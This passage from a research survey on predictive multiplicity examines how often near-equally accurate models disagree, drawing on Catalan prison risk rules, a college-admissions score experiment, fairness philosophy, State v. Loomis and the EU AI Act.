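6. If the verdict depends on the configuration, audit the one in use or require a more precise one.

For the 24-billion-parameter model, such a report would give a statistical parity gap of 4.2 to 5.7 points across configurations and a sampling interval of 4.3 to 7.0 points for the strict version. A reader could then see that neither "pass" nor "fail" was secure.

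The range covers only the configurations on the auditor's list. If the processor, driver or serving program changes, the audit is open again until a rerun gives the same decisions and verdicts. Outsiders also cannot currently verify how a company runs a model they reach only over the internet. Cost is a smaller obstacle. On an H100, a million decisions by the smaller language model cost about $42 with strict 32-bit arithmetic and $10 with TF32.

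Step 4 requires a count of changed decisions because group totals can hide them. In the readmission data, Zhang and Chu also tried a rule that always flags the 10% of hospital stays with the highest scores, as a hospital with a fixed number of places might. The 8-bit version of the smaller language model flagged 1,994 stays, the same number as the reference, but 232 of them were stays the reference had not flagged.

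## Field studies in prisons and college admissions

Most of the models in the retraining experiments never influenced a real decision. Two studies from 2026 are closer to practice. Singh and Castillo used Catalan prison records to measure how often near-best models make conflicting predictions about the same person. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues showed admissions officers one of two scores for each applicant and checked whether the choice of score affected who was admitted.

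### RisCanvi and its records

RisCanvi is a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Its full version uses 43 features of a prisoner. Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which criminal activity began, and 23 can change, such as education or drug use. A logistic regression combines them, and cutoffs then assign a low, medium or high risk of recidivism. Prison staff use the result in their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole.

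Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit, tested the full version on 2,251 people released in 2015. When only the high level counted as a flag, the false positive rate was 6.4% and the false negative rate was 81.3%. The false positive rate for Spanish nationals was about 1.8 times that for foreigners, but because both rates were low, the gap was probably about 3 percentage points. Nobody had updated the weights or cutoffs since May 2017.

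One obstacle to updating the tool is that someone has to work out who reoffended. A return to prison is not always recidivism, because courts can be slow and a person may finish one sentence only to go back for an older crime. Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition into rules that a computer can apply:

1. Go through the person's court cases, ignoring the one that led to the sentence just served.
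2. If a case ended in conviction, take the date of the earliest crime in it that the person committed after release.
3. If the case led to detention before trial, take the date of detention.
4. Label the person a recidivist if any of these dates is within five years of release.

Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of the labels and explained the mistakes, and Singh and Castillo revised the rules until no mistakes remained. The final rules reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. They produced labels for 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's developers had used. Of these releases, 39% ended in recidivism. The labels avoid some of the problems with the COMPAS data because they do not count every arrest as an offence, but they still leave out crimes that the police never solved.

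The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. For training, Singh and Castillo used all 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014 and another 1,958 from 2015 to 2018. From the later years they could include only people already known to have reoffended, because the roughly 5,500 others had not yet been free for five years. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were recidivists, nearly twice the share in the test set. Singh and Castillo point out that any institution training on recent releases would face the same problem. They tried training on the 2010 to 2014 releases alone, but the models were less accurate.

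### The search for accurate rules with small gaps

The new models are scoring rules that a person could apply by hand. Each feature has a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, where a higher value means more risk, and a whole-number weight between 0 and 100. The rule flags anyone whose weighted total reaches a threshold. Because no weight can be negative, an improvement such as giving up drugs can never raise a person's score. This property is called monotonicity.

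An optimisation program called SLIM first looked for the weights with the lowest balanced error, which is the average of the FPR and the FNR. A second program, FairSLIM, then searched the rules within one percentage point of that error for the smallest equalised odds gap. Singh and Castillo kept the rules whose gap was within 5% of the smallest found. They ran this search from ten random starting points and pooled the results, which gave 78 rules.

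Both programs ran out of time before proving that any solution was the best possible. The 78 rules are therefore only a sample of the good rules, and "near-best" means close to the best rule SLIM found.

### How often the 78 rules agreed

All 78 rules made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test set. Average self-consistency was 91%, far above the worst case of about 54% for a pool this size with 35% error. A typical SLIM rule flagged about 55% of the test set, so the agreement was not just a result of the rules rarely flagging anyone.

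The average understates how unstable the remaining predictions were. If two randomly chosen rules disagree 9% of the time overall, and all the disagreement falls on about 30% of the people, then two rules disagree about one of those people roughly 30% of the time. A split of 64 rules predicting one outcome and 14 predicting the other would produce that rate. For more than 500 of the 1,881 people, the prediction depended to some extent on which rule the prison used.

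The 78 rules agreed even though their weights varied widely, likely in part because many features overlap. A rule that gives a large weight to criminal friendships may flag mostly the same people as one that gives a large weight to antisocial values.

The rules disagreed mostly about people whose scores were, on average across the rules, close to the threshold. The decisions that rounding errors reversed were also concentrated near the threshold. This suggests that a prison with only one rule could treat a score near the threshold as a warning, though Singh and Castillo measured the distance across the whole pool and did not test that use.

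### Giving each person the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreements in the prisoner's favour. Their lowest-risk rule gives each person the lowest score that any of the 78 rules assigns, so it flags someone only if all 78 do. They base it on *favor rei*, the legal principle of deciding for the defendant when in doubt.

The table compares it on the test set with RisCanvi, with an average SLIM rule, and with CatBoost, a decision-tree method that Dribia Data Research had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups.

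| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | SLIM | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| FNR | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| FPR gap | 7.5 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| FNR gap | 15.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy, but only because it flags so few people. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy is more informative here. It is the average of two shares, the share of recidivists classified correctly and the share of non-recidivists classified correctly, and it is almost equal for the three alternatives.

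The lowest-risk rule therefore mainly exchanges one kind of error for another. Compared with the average SLIM rule, it wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the roughly 1,340 people who did not reoffend, but missed about 77 more of the roughly 545 who did. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this risk to public safety, but add that the lowest-risk rule still misses far fewer recidivists than RisCanvi, which missed about 460.

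The exchange looks good partly because the training data is missing non-recidivists. Rules trained on such data tend to flag too many people, and requiring a unanimous vote corrects for that. Singh and Castillo give this as one reason for the unanimous rule's success. Another is that most people do not reoffend. The rule performed better than a majority vote, a randomly chosen rule and a highest-risk rule, but they did not compare it with the simpler option of raising a single rule's threshold.

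The small gaps should be read with some caution because of sampling error. With about 1,340 non-recidivists, that error would be about 5 points either way on the FPR gap between nationals and foreigners, and about 8 on the FNR gap. On the training data, the lowest-risk rule's gaps were much larger, at 14.2 and 8.9 points. It is also unclear which groups the 0.5-point gap is between. Singh and Castillo define groups by combining age, sex and nationality, but the test set probably included only about 70 women. A group such as young foreign women would have been so small that one error would change its FPR by many points. The published gap is therefore probably between broader groups.

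The lowest-risk rule gives everyone the same treatment only if the pool of rules does not change. Adding a rule can clear more people but cannot flag more. A person cleared by only one of the 78 rules might be flagged if a new search failed to find that rule. Singh and Castillo found that average agreement hardly changed in smaller pools, but they did not check whether a rebuilt pool would clear the same people.

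### Comparison with the COMPAS experiments

Singh and Castillo contrast their result with the severe instability that earlier studies found on the COMPAS data. Those studies also assembled their models differently.

| | Catalan prisons | COMPAS, resampling (Cooper and colleagues) | COMPAS, exact search (Marx and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of differences | Starting point and course of the search | Training sample | Any change of weights within the error limit |
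| Limit on error | Within 1 point of the best found | None | Within 1 point of the best |
| Limit on group gaps | Close to the smallest found | None | None |
| Monotonic | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Type of model | Whole-number scoring rules | Logistic regression, trees and forests | Linear models |
| Features | 43 | 404 | 18 |

The Catalan rules were clearly more stable than random forests, which were unstable for about half of the COMPAS defendants. The difference is much less clear for logistic regression, which is closer to the Catalan rules and left only 22–23% of defendants with a self-consistency below 0.75. The published Catalan figures imply that the equivalent share there could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. About 30% of people in Catalonia had any conflicting prediction, compared with the 10% that Marx and colleagues found with ordinary training and the 44% they found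 with an exact search. The Catalan rules may therefore be no more stable than comparable models of the COMPAS data.

If they are more stable, several differences could explain it:

- **The same training data.** All 78 rules learned from the same 10,135 releases. Resampling would have added a source of disagreement that the Catalan study leaves out.
- **The limit on error.** Cooper and colleagues set none, and their less accurate models probably disagreed more often.
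- **Monotonicity.** The Catalan rules can differ on how much a feature matters, but not on whether it raises or lowers risk.
- **Small group gaps.** Requiring them excludes some accurate rules, but imposing equal error rates did not reliably make predictions more stable in the experiments by Long and colleagues.
- **More records.** The Catalan rules had roughly twice as many training cases as the COMPAS models. More data often helps, though it was not enough to make random forests stable on the Texas mortgage applications.

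Singh and Castillo suggest that monotonicity and the small gaps contributed. The study did not directly test any of the five explanations, because it did not build a comparison pool without these restrictions or retrain the rules on resampled releases. Better prediction is a less likely explanation, since the Catalan rules misclassified 35% of people and logistic regression on COMPAS misclassified 33%.

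The search also cannot rule out conflicting predictions for the other 70% of people. Singh and Castillo say that their result describes only the models their procedure found. To learn whether some acceptable rule would reverse a particular person's prediction, they would have to run a separate search for each person, as Marx and colleagues did. Singh and Castillo leave that to future work.

The study also cautions that its result may not apply to places with different laws, records or tools. It shows other prison services that many different near-best rules do not necessarily produce many conflicting predictions, but each service would have to measure its own rate of disagreement. Services that regularly reassess prisoners face a further problem that the study does not address. If a new model gives less weight to a feature on which a prisoner has improved, the prisoner's score may not fall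 as expected.

### Two scores for each college applicant

RisCanvi's predictions are advisory, and people can overrule them. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi level and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole. Singh and Castillo did not study how staff or judges would respond to the new rules, so the conflicting predictions in their study might not lead to conflicting decisions.

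Lee and colleagues tested that last step at a highly selective university in the United States. Many applicants in the 2021–22 admissions cycle did not submit standardised test scores, and the university wanted another signal to help officers decide which applications to read early or reread. The researchers trained two models to predict admission from school records, essays, activities and other application details, using the previous year's applications for Model 1 and the previous two years' for Model 2. When tested on early applicants from the 2021–22 cycle, the models ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 81% and 82% of the time, respectively.

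For each of 19,545 applications, a computer randomly chose which of two models' scores the officers would see. The score ran from 1 to 10, each number covering a tenth of applicants, and the officers did not know which model had produced it. Because the models were similarly accurate, the researchers could vary the score without giving some applicants one they knew to be worse, which would have been unethical.

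The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. The average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the scale and least common at the ends. Neither model gave higher scores overall.

### Whether the score changed the decision

Lee and colleagues studied applicants who had two different scores, comparing those whose admissions officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one. They call the difference in admission rates "algorithmic sensitivity".

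| | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | +0.29 points | 0.48 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | +0.56 points | 0.46 |
| Both | 14,305 | +0.42 points | 0.33 |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither are the separate estimates by sex, nationality, minority status and whether the applicant's parents had gone to college. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

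The 95% interval, about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, is wide relative to the admission rate. The university admitted only about 4.0% of applicants whose officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise their chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out a large average effect, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to applicants.

Lee and colleagues also report that the effect did not grow consistently with the difference between the two scores. For applicants to whom Model 1 gave the higher score, the table for that breakdown subtracts the admission rates in the wrong order, which reverses the sign of every effect. The overall results above are correct. The next table corrects the signs and combines the two directions.

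| Difference between scores | Applicants | Model 1 higher | Model 2 higher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |

With the signs corrected, the results give less support to the claim that officers ignored even substantial differences. Among applicants whose scores differed by 2 to 6 points, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by about 1.1 percentage points, from roughly 3.1% to 4.2%, with a standard error of 0.4. This would ordinarily count as statistically significant, but the grouping was chosen after looking at the results, which makes chance findings more likely. The effect also does not rise steadily with the score difference, and it is strongly negative at a difference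 of 5. The corrected table does not settle whether large score differences affected some decisions.

The same error affects a check on applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points and two significant results in opposite directions. Correcting the error changes the average to about +0.5 points, give or take about 2, and makes both significant results positive.

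### Why officers may not have responded

Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or may have used them but discounted modest differences. Either could explain the small average effect, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores influenced decisions, but the models were trained to predict this university's admissions decisions, so admission rates would rise with the scores even if no officer looked at them.

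The university also limited the scores' role. Officers read essays and recommendation letters, and they made the final decisions without automatically admitting or rejecting anyone based on a score. Lee and colleagues think these conditions may have weakened the scores' influence, but they did not vary the conditions to test this.

Even when the score has little effect on decisions, two officers could disagree about the same application, whichever score they saw. The experiment did not measure how often that happened. It also did not test equalised odds, because admissions has no later outcome that shows which decisions were correct.

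### Evidence from other institutions

The admissions result is most relevant where experienced staff review each case in full and treat the score as one factor among many. It is weak evidence about a lender that rejects everyone below a threshold, because a different score can then change the decision directly. The result also covers only two models, trained on overlapping years of data. Models that differ in type or features might disagree in other ways, and officers might respond differently.

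Lee and colleagues review studies of courts and child welfare that show how much responses to risk scores can vary. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

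Human discretion can also increase differences between groups. After Kentucky began recommending bail decisions based on risk scores, judges overrode the recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Equal error rates in the score would not have prevented this difference, because it arose after judges saw the score.

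## Arguments, law and survey evidence on whether unstable decisions are unfair

About 30% of the people in the Catalan test set received conflicting predictions from rules that were almost equally accurate. Counting such conflicts cannot settle whether they wrong anyone, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the answer. Courts and legislators have barely addressed the question. In a survey, members of the public were less worried about such conflicts than the researchers had expected.

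### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They consider what someone refused a loan or a job might mean by "arbitrary".

An applicant who calls a decision arbitrary might mean that it was unpredictable, that no rule governed it, or that it was unreasonable. An employer owes applicants predictability only if it has promised it, for example by announcing its criteria. The second complaint does not apply to algorithmic decisions, because an algorithm is a rule. A lender acts reasonably if its method serves its own aims, and one mistaken rejection does not show that the method fails, because every method makes mistakes. The applicant would therefore have to complain that the lender should have used a more profitable method, and Creel and Hellman see no reason why a lender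 would owe applicants that. Rejecting people for their race is wrong even when race helps to predict default, so arbitrariness cannot be what makes it wrong.

Predictive multiplicity further weakens the applicant's complaint. If two models are equally accurate, they serve the lender equally well, so the applicant cannot say that the lender chose badly.

However, the argument does not extend to COMPAS. In two footnotes, Creel and Hellman exempt criminal justice because the stakes are so high that institutions have a duty to be accurate. A defendant may therefore have a claim that a loan applicant lacks. Creel and Hellman do not say what this duty requires when several models are equally accurate.

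### A fixed rule for everyone

A court could reply that it applies one model to every defendant. Two people with identical records get the same score, which is what consistency ordinarily means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both comparative complaints, that someone else was treated better, and non-comparative complaints, that a person was treated worse than they should have been. Applying one fixed rule to everyone addresses many comparative complaints, since nobody in the county was judged by the rival model.

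The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have an institution choose one model over others that are equally accurate (discussed in Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022, *Model Multiplicity*). On this view, an employer may pick the model with the least disparate impact, and people who would have done better under another model have no grounds to object.

Laws also draw sharp lines. A voting age of 18 treats people born a day apart differently, and few consider it unfair. A legislature chooses the age in public and can defend it, and everyone knows in advance which side of the line they are on. But a random seed can decide which of two defendants gets flagged without anyone realising there was a choice. Black and colleagues reserve the word "arbitrary" for choices made without thought, or without awareness that a choice exists. They contrast these with random choices, in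 which someone deliberately leaves the result to chance.

The reply also depends on the rule staying fixed. When an institution retrains its model, some predictions change, which researchers call predictive churn. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* treats this as a separate form of arbitrariness. Two defendants with the same record, one assessed in June and the other in July, may face different rules. Zhang and Chu's tests showed that a new number format can have this effect even without retraining.

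Creel and Hellman accept that even a rule that never changes can treat similar people differently, but they do not regard this as a further wrong. A hiring tool that accepts one of two equally skilled workers and rejects the other is worse at its task than it could be, but they argue that a poor method does not in itself wrong applicants.

### The same rule everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that scale makes unstable decisions wrong. More than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used the same automated service, HireVue, to screen job candidates. If many employers share a tool that misjudges someone, that person loses access to a large part of the job market. The tool may satisfy any of the usual group fairness metrics and still misjudge the same people every time.

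Suppose that 30% of equally accurate models would reject a certain qualified applicant, who applies to five employers. If all five use the same model, drawn at random, the chance that they all reject the applicant is 30%. If each employer independently draws its own model, the chance is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. The applicant passes 3.5 screenings on average in both cases, but is far more likely to be rejected by every employer when they share a model.

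In this example, the harm comes from agreement between employers, so more stable decisions are not always better. Disagreement helps an applicant only if some of the models would accept them. Creel and Hellman also say that exclusion on this scale needs a justification even when the tool is accurate. Arbitrariness matters indirectly, because exclusion by an arbitrary tool has no justification.

They favour breaking up monopolies in screening software but doubt this would be enough, because rival companies often train on the same data and reproduce the same mistakes. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) adds that discouraging a shared model is impractical where a country deliberately has only one decision-maker, as with immigration. Criminal courts are similar, since a defendant in Broward County could not apply to another county for bail.

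### Lotteries between good models

Creel and Hellman propose keeping several good models and drawing one at random for each decision. In their example, 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model accepts all the qualified applicants except Juan, and an equally accurate one accepts all of them except Alice. If every company uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Drawing a model at random gives both a chance without reducing accuracy, and a good model still selects each accepted applicant for a reason.

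Black and colleagues agree that chance has a place, but they match the method to the setting.

| Method | How it works | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each person gets the decision that most models favour | Governments, which have a special legal duty to be consistent |
| Random prediction | A new draw selects the model for each decision | Frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show |
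| Random model | Each institution draws one model and keeps using it | Hiring and lending by separate companies |

For hiring, they therefore prefer that each company make a single draw, rather than the repeated draws that Creel and Hellman recommend. Both methods prevent the whole market from sharing one model's mistakes, but with a single draw, all of a company's applicants face the same rule.

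The argument for lotteries is strongest when there are fewer places than equally good candidates, because some of them must be rejected. It is weaker for detention before trial, because no fixed number of jail places must be filled and a judge who cannot tell two defendants apart can release both. The lotteries used to equalise error rates have a different purpose and need a separate defence.

### Justifying the choice of model

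Black and colleagues argue, contrary to Creel and Hellman, that isolated arbitrariness matters. Accuracy seemed to justify using a model because people assumed that one model was the most accurate. If several models are equally accurate, a lender cannot cite accuracy alone to explain why it used one that rejected an applicant whom another would have accepted. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three US credit bureaus.

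They also cite two US statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which require lenders to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. This requirement applies even when the applicant could go to another lender, which suggests that Congress was concerned about arbitrary decisions themselves and not only about exclusion from the whole market.

This is fairly weak evidence for a general right. Creel and Hellman point out that such explanations also help to expose discrimination, let people correct false records and show them what to improve. Black and colleagues acknowledge that, unless someone alleges disparate impact, the statutes require an explanation of the decision but not a justification of the model behind it.

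They propose a "meta-rule", a written list of conditions that any acceptable model must meet, with a reason for each. A lender might require more than 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal true positive rates across groups. It would also record how much time and money it had to search for a model. Several models may still qualify, in which case the lender would choose one of the three methods in the table. Equal error rates can therefore be part of a justification but not all of it. The Catalan rules met a condition of this kind and still produced different decisions.

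Multiplicity also makes it possible to choose a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy. US law already puts some pressure on lenders to do so, because a practice with a disparate impact is unlawful if a less harmful alternative would serve the business equally well. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues propose an explicit duty to search for such models in housing, employment and credit. A lender that fulfilled this duty could at least give rejected applicants a reason for its choice of model.

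### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

If fairness required only equal error rates, unstable decisions would matter less to this debate. Some philosophers deny that fairness requires equal error rates at all. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who are each given a coin at random and then sent at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a rule predicts heads if that chance is above 50% and tails if it is below.

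| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The rule ignores which room a coin is in, and no other rule could predict better. Hedden therefore concludes that it is perfectly fair, although it violates equalised odds, predictive parity and statistical parity. The two rooms have equal base rates, so the violations must have another cause, which is that the coins in room A are easier to predict. Hedden examines eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements of fairness.

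Hedden does not claim that COMPAS resembles the coins. Race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and therefore the features a tool uses. Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. In a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, other researchers argue that the example does not apply to most deployed systems, which predict what one person will do from data about other people. They say equal error rates might still be necessary for some of these systems.

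The example also excludes instability by design. Its labels give the true chances, so one rule is best. A court has no such labels and could use any of many rules that perform about equally well. Hedden considers only unfairness to people because of their group, and notes that someone treated worse for no reason may suffer a different kind of unfairness. The argument therefore does not settle whether unstable decisions are unfair.

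Before co-writing *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Deborah Hellman defended the relevance of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She proposes the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a measure. In ProPublica's original table, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so errors were tilted much more toward false positives for Black defendants.

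Hellman regards unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The coin example supports this caution, since the same harmless rule gives a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman and Hedden therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would let an auditor treat the COMPAS gaps as grounds for further investigation.

Reuben Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), questions whether individual and group fairness conflict in principle. Someone who wants equal error rates may believe that past injustice has distorted people's records. The same concern can inform a decision to treat similar people alike, because that requires deciding which differences between people count. If police arrest Black residents more readily, two defendants with different arrest records may still count as similar. Binns attributes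 the conflict to applying metrics without asking what makes a particular situation unfair.

Binns's argument concerns the reasons for choosing a measure of similarity, so it does not contradict the proofs that particular metrics conflict. Binns also distinguishes similarity-based fairness from individual justice, the legal idea that a court should judge each case on its own merits. A model that treats everyone with the same recorded features alike satisfies similarity-based fairness but may violate individual justice, because it judges each person by a generalisation.

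### COMPAS in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin

A defendant raised that objection in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

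Loomis argued that using the score in his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said that the secret formula prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score relied on data about groups and so denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

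The court also set limits. A judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that:

- the formula is secret
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether such tools rate minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately
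- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

The Loomis ruling did not consider whether decisions are stable. Loomis could have learned from checking the inputs whether COMPAS had the right facts, but not whether an equally accurate tool would have rated him as low risk, and none of the warnings mentions that possibility. The ruling's limits on how judges use the score would still reduce the harm from an unstable one if judges followed them. This is hard to verify, because a judge can list independent reasons and still have been influenced by the score. The ruling governs sentencing in Wisconsin and does not cover pretrial release in Florida.

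### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Its definition of these authorities includes those that carry out criminal penalties, such as prison services. The Act also bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings.

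Singh and Castillo cite these requirements and treat conflicting predictions from equally accurate models as an obstacle to consistency. The text seems narrower, since it requires one system to keep performing well and does not address whether another system would have decided a case differently. Two tools with the same accuracy could both comply and still disagree about many prisoners. Churn and changes in number format fit the wording better, because they affect a single system over its lifetime. But if overall accuracy stayed the same, a provider could argue that even these changes left the system's performance consistent.

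The Act does not require equalised odds either. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not name a metric. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Like the US credit statutes, it does not clearly oblige anyone to explain why they chose one model over another.

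None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin for risk assessment tools in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing the risk of reoffending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

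### What members of the public think

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed people who might be subject to such decisions. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 358 responses. Each respondent considered one of eight tasks, which the researchers chose using a preliminary survey of 199 people.

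| | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Preventive care plan, further tests for a tumour | Job probation, tax audit |
| Low stakes | Airline seat upgrade, early access to a discount app | Rebooking from an overfull flight, removal of fake reviews |

Respondents first read a general explanation of multiplicity. They then rated the AI system for their task on four questions, two about whether it would make good and fair decisions and two about whether its use was appropriate. They next learned that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first but sometimes contradicted it, and they answered the same questions again.

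The average rating hardly changed (p = 0.70). On a seven-point scale, scores for the outcomes fell by 0.12 points and scores for the use of the model rose by 0.13. Each change is small, equivalent to about one respondent in eight moving one step. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but Meyer and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

The survey may have missed a larger effect because all participants had read about multiplicity before giving their first ratings. It therefore measured only the effect of hearing that multiplicity applied to the task at hand. The survey also had no comparison group that answered twice without this information, so some of the change may come from repeating the questions.

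Respondents had much clearer opinions about what to do when the models disagree. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected options, some of which carried a small cost. The table shows how often respondents chose each option when it was offered. The middle four figures are calculated from the published differences between options.

| When the two models disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
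| Train a more complex model and use its decision | 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Keep the original model's decision | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

Random choice came last, although its difference from the worse outcome could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Keeping the original model, which institutions normally do, was unpopular but not overwhelmingly. Meyer and colleagues point out that for someone who faces a system once, an unexamined model and a random draw are much the same, since neither result is known beforehand. Respondents may have valued a predictable rule, or assumed that a machine could always find a better answer than chance.

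Before seeing the list, 244 of the 358 respondents suggested in their own words that a human decision-maker should resolve a disagreement, and only 10 suggested chance. But the survey had described each AI system as good because it usually agreed with experts, which made an expert the obvious choice to settle a dispute. It did not mention that two experts might also disagree. Sending every disputed case to an expert would also be expensive if models conflict about a third or half of all people.

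Singh and Castillo cite the survey as a reason not to resolve conflicts between recidivism models at random. None of the survey's eight tasks involved criminal justice, so the survey supports their argument only by analogy. It gives even less support to their lowest-risk rule, which resolves disagreements in the prisoner's favour, because giving people the better outcome was about 16 points less popular for punishments than for rewards.

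An institution can use these results to predict which procedures people are likely to accept, and a court that drew lots between models should expect objections. The results cannot establish that a lottery is unfair, since people can dislike a fair procedure or accept an unfair one they don't fully understand. The respondents were also judging hypothetical decisions about other people. Meyer and colleagues expect ratings to fall if people learn that an equally good model would have reversed a decision about them personally, but they did not test this.
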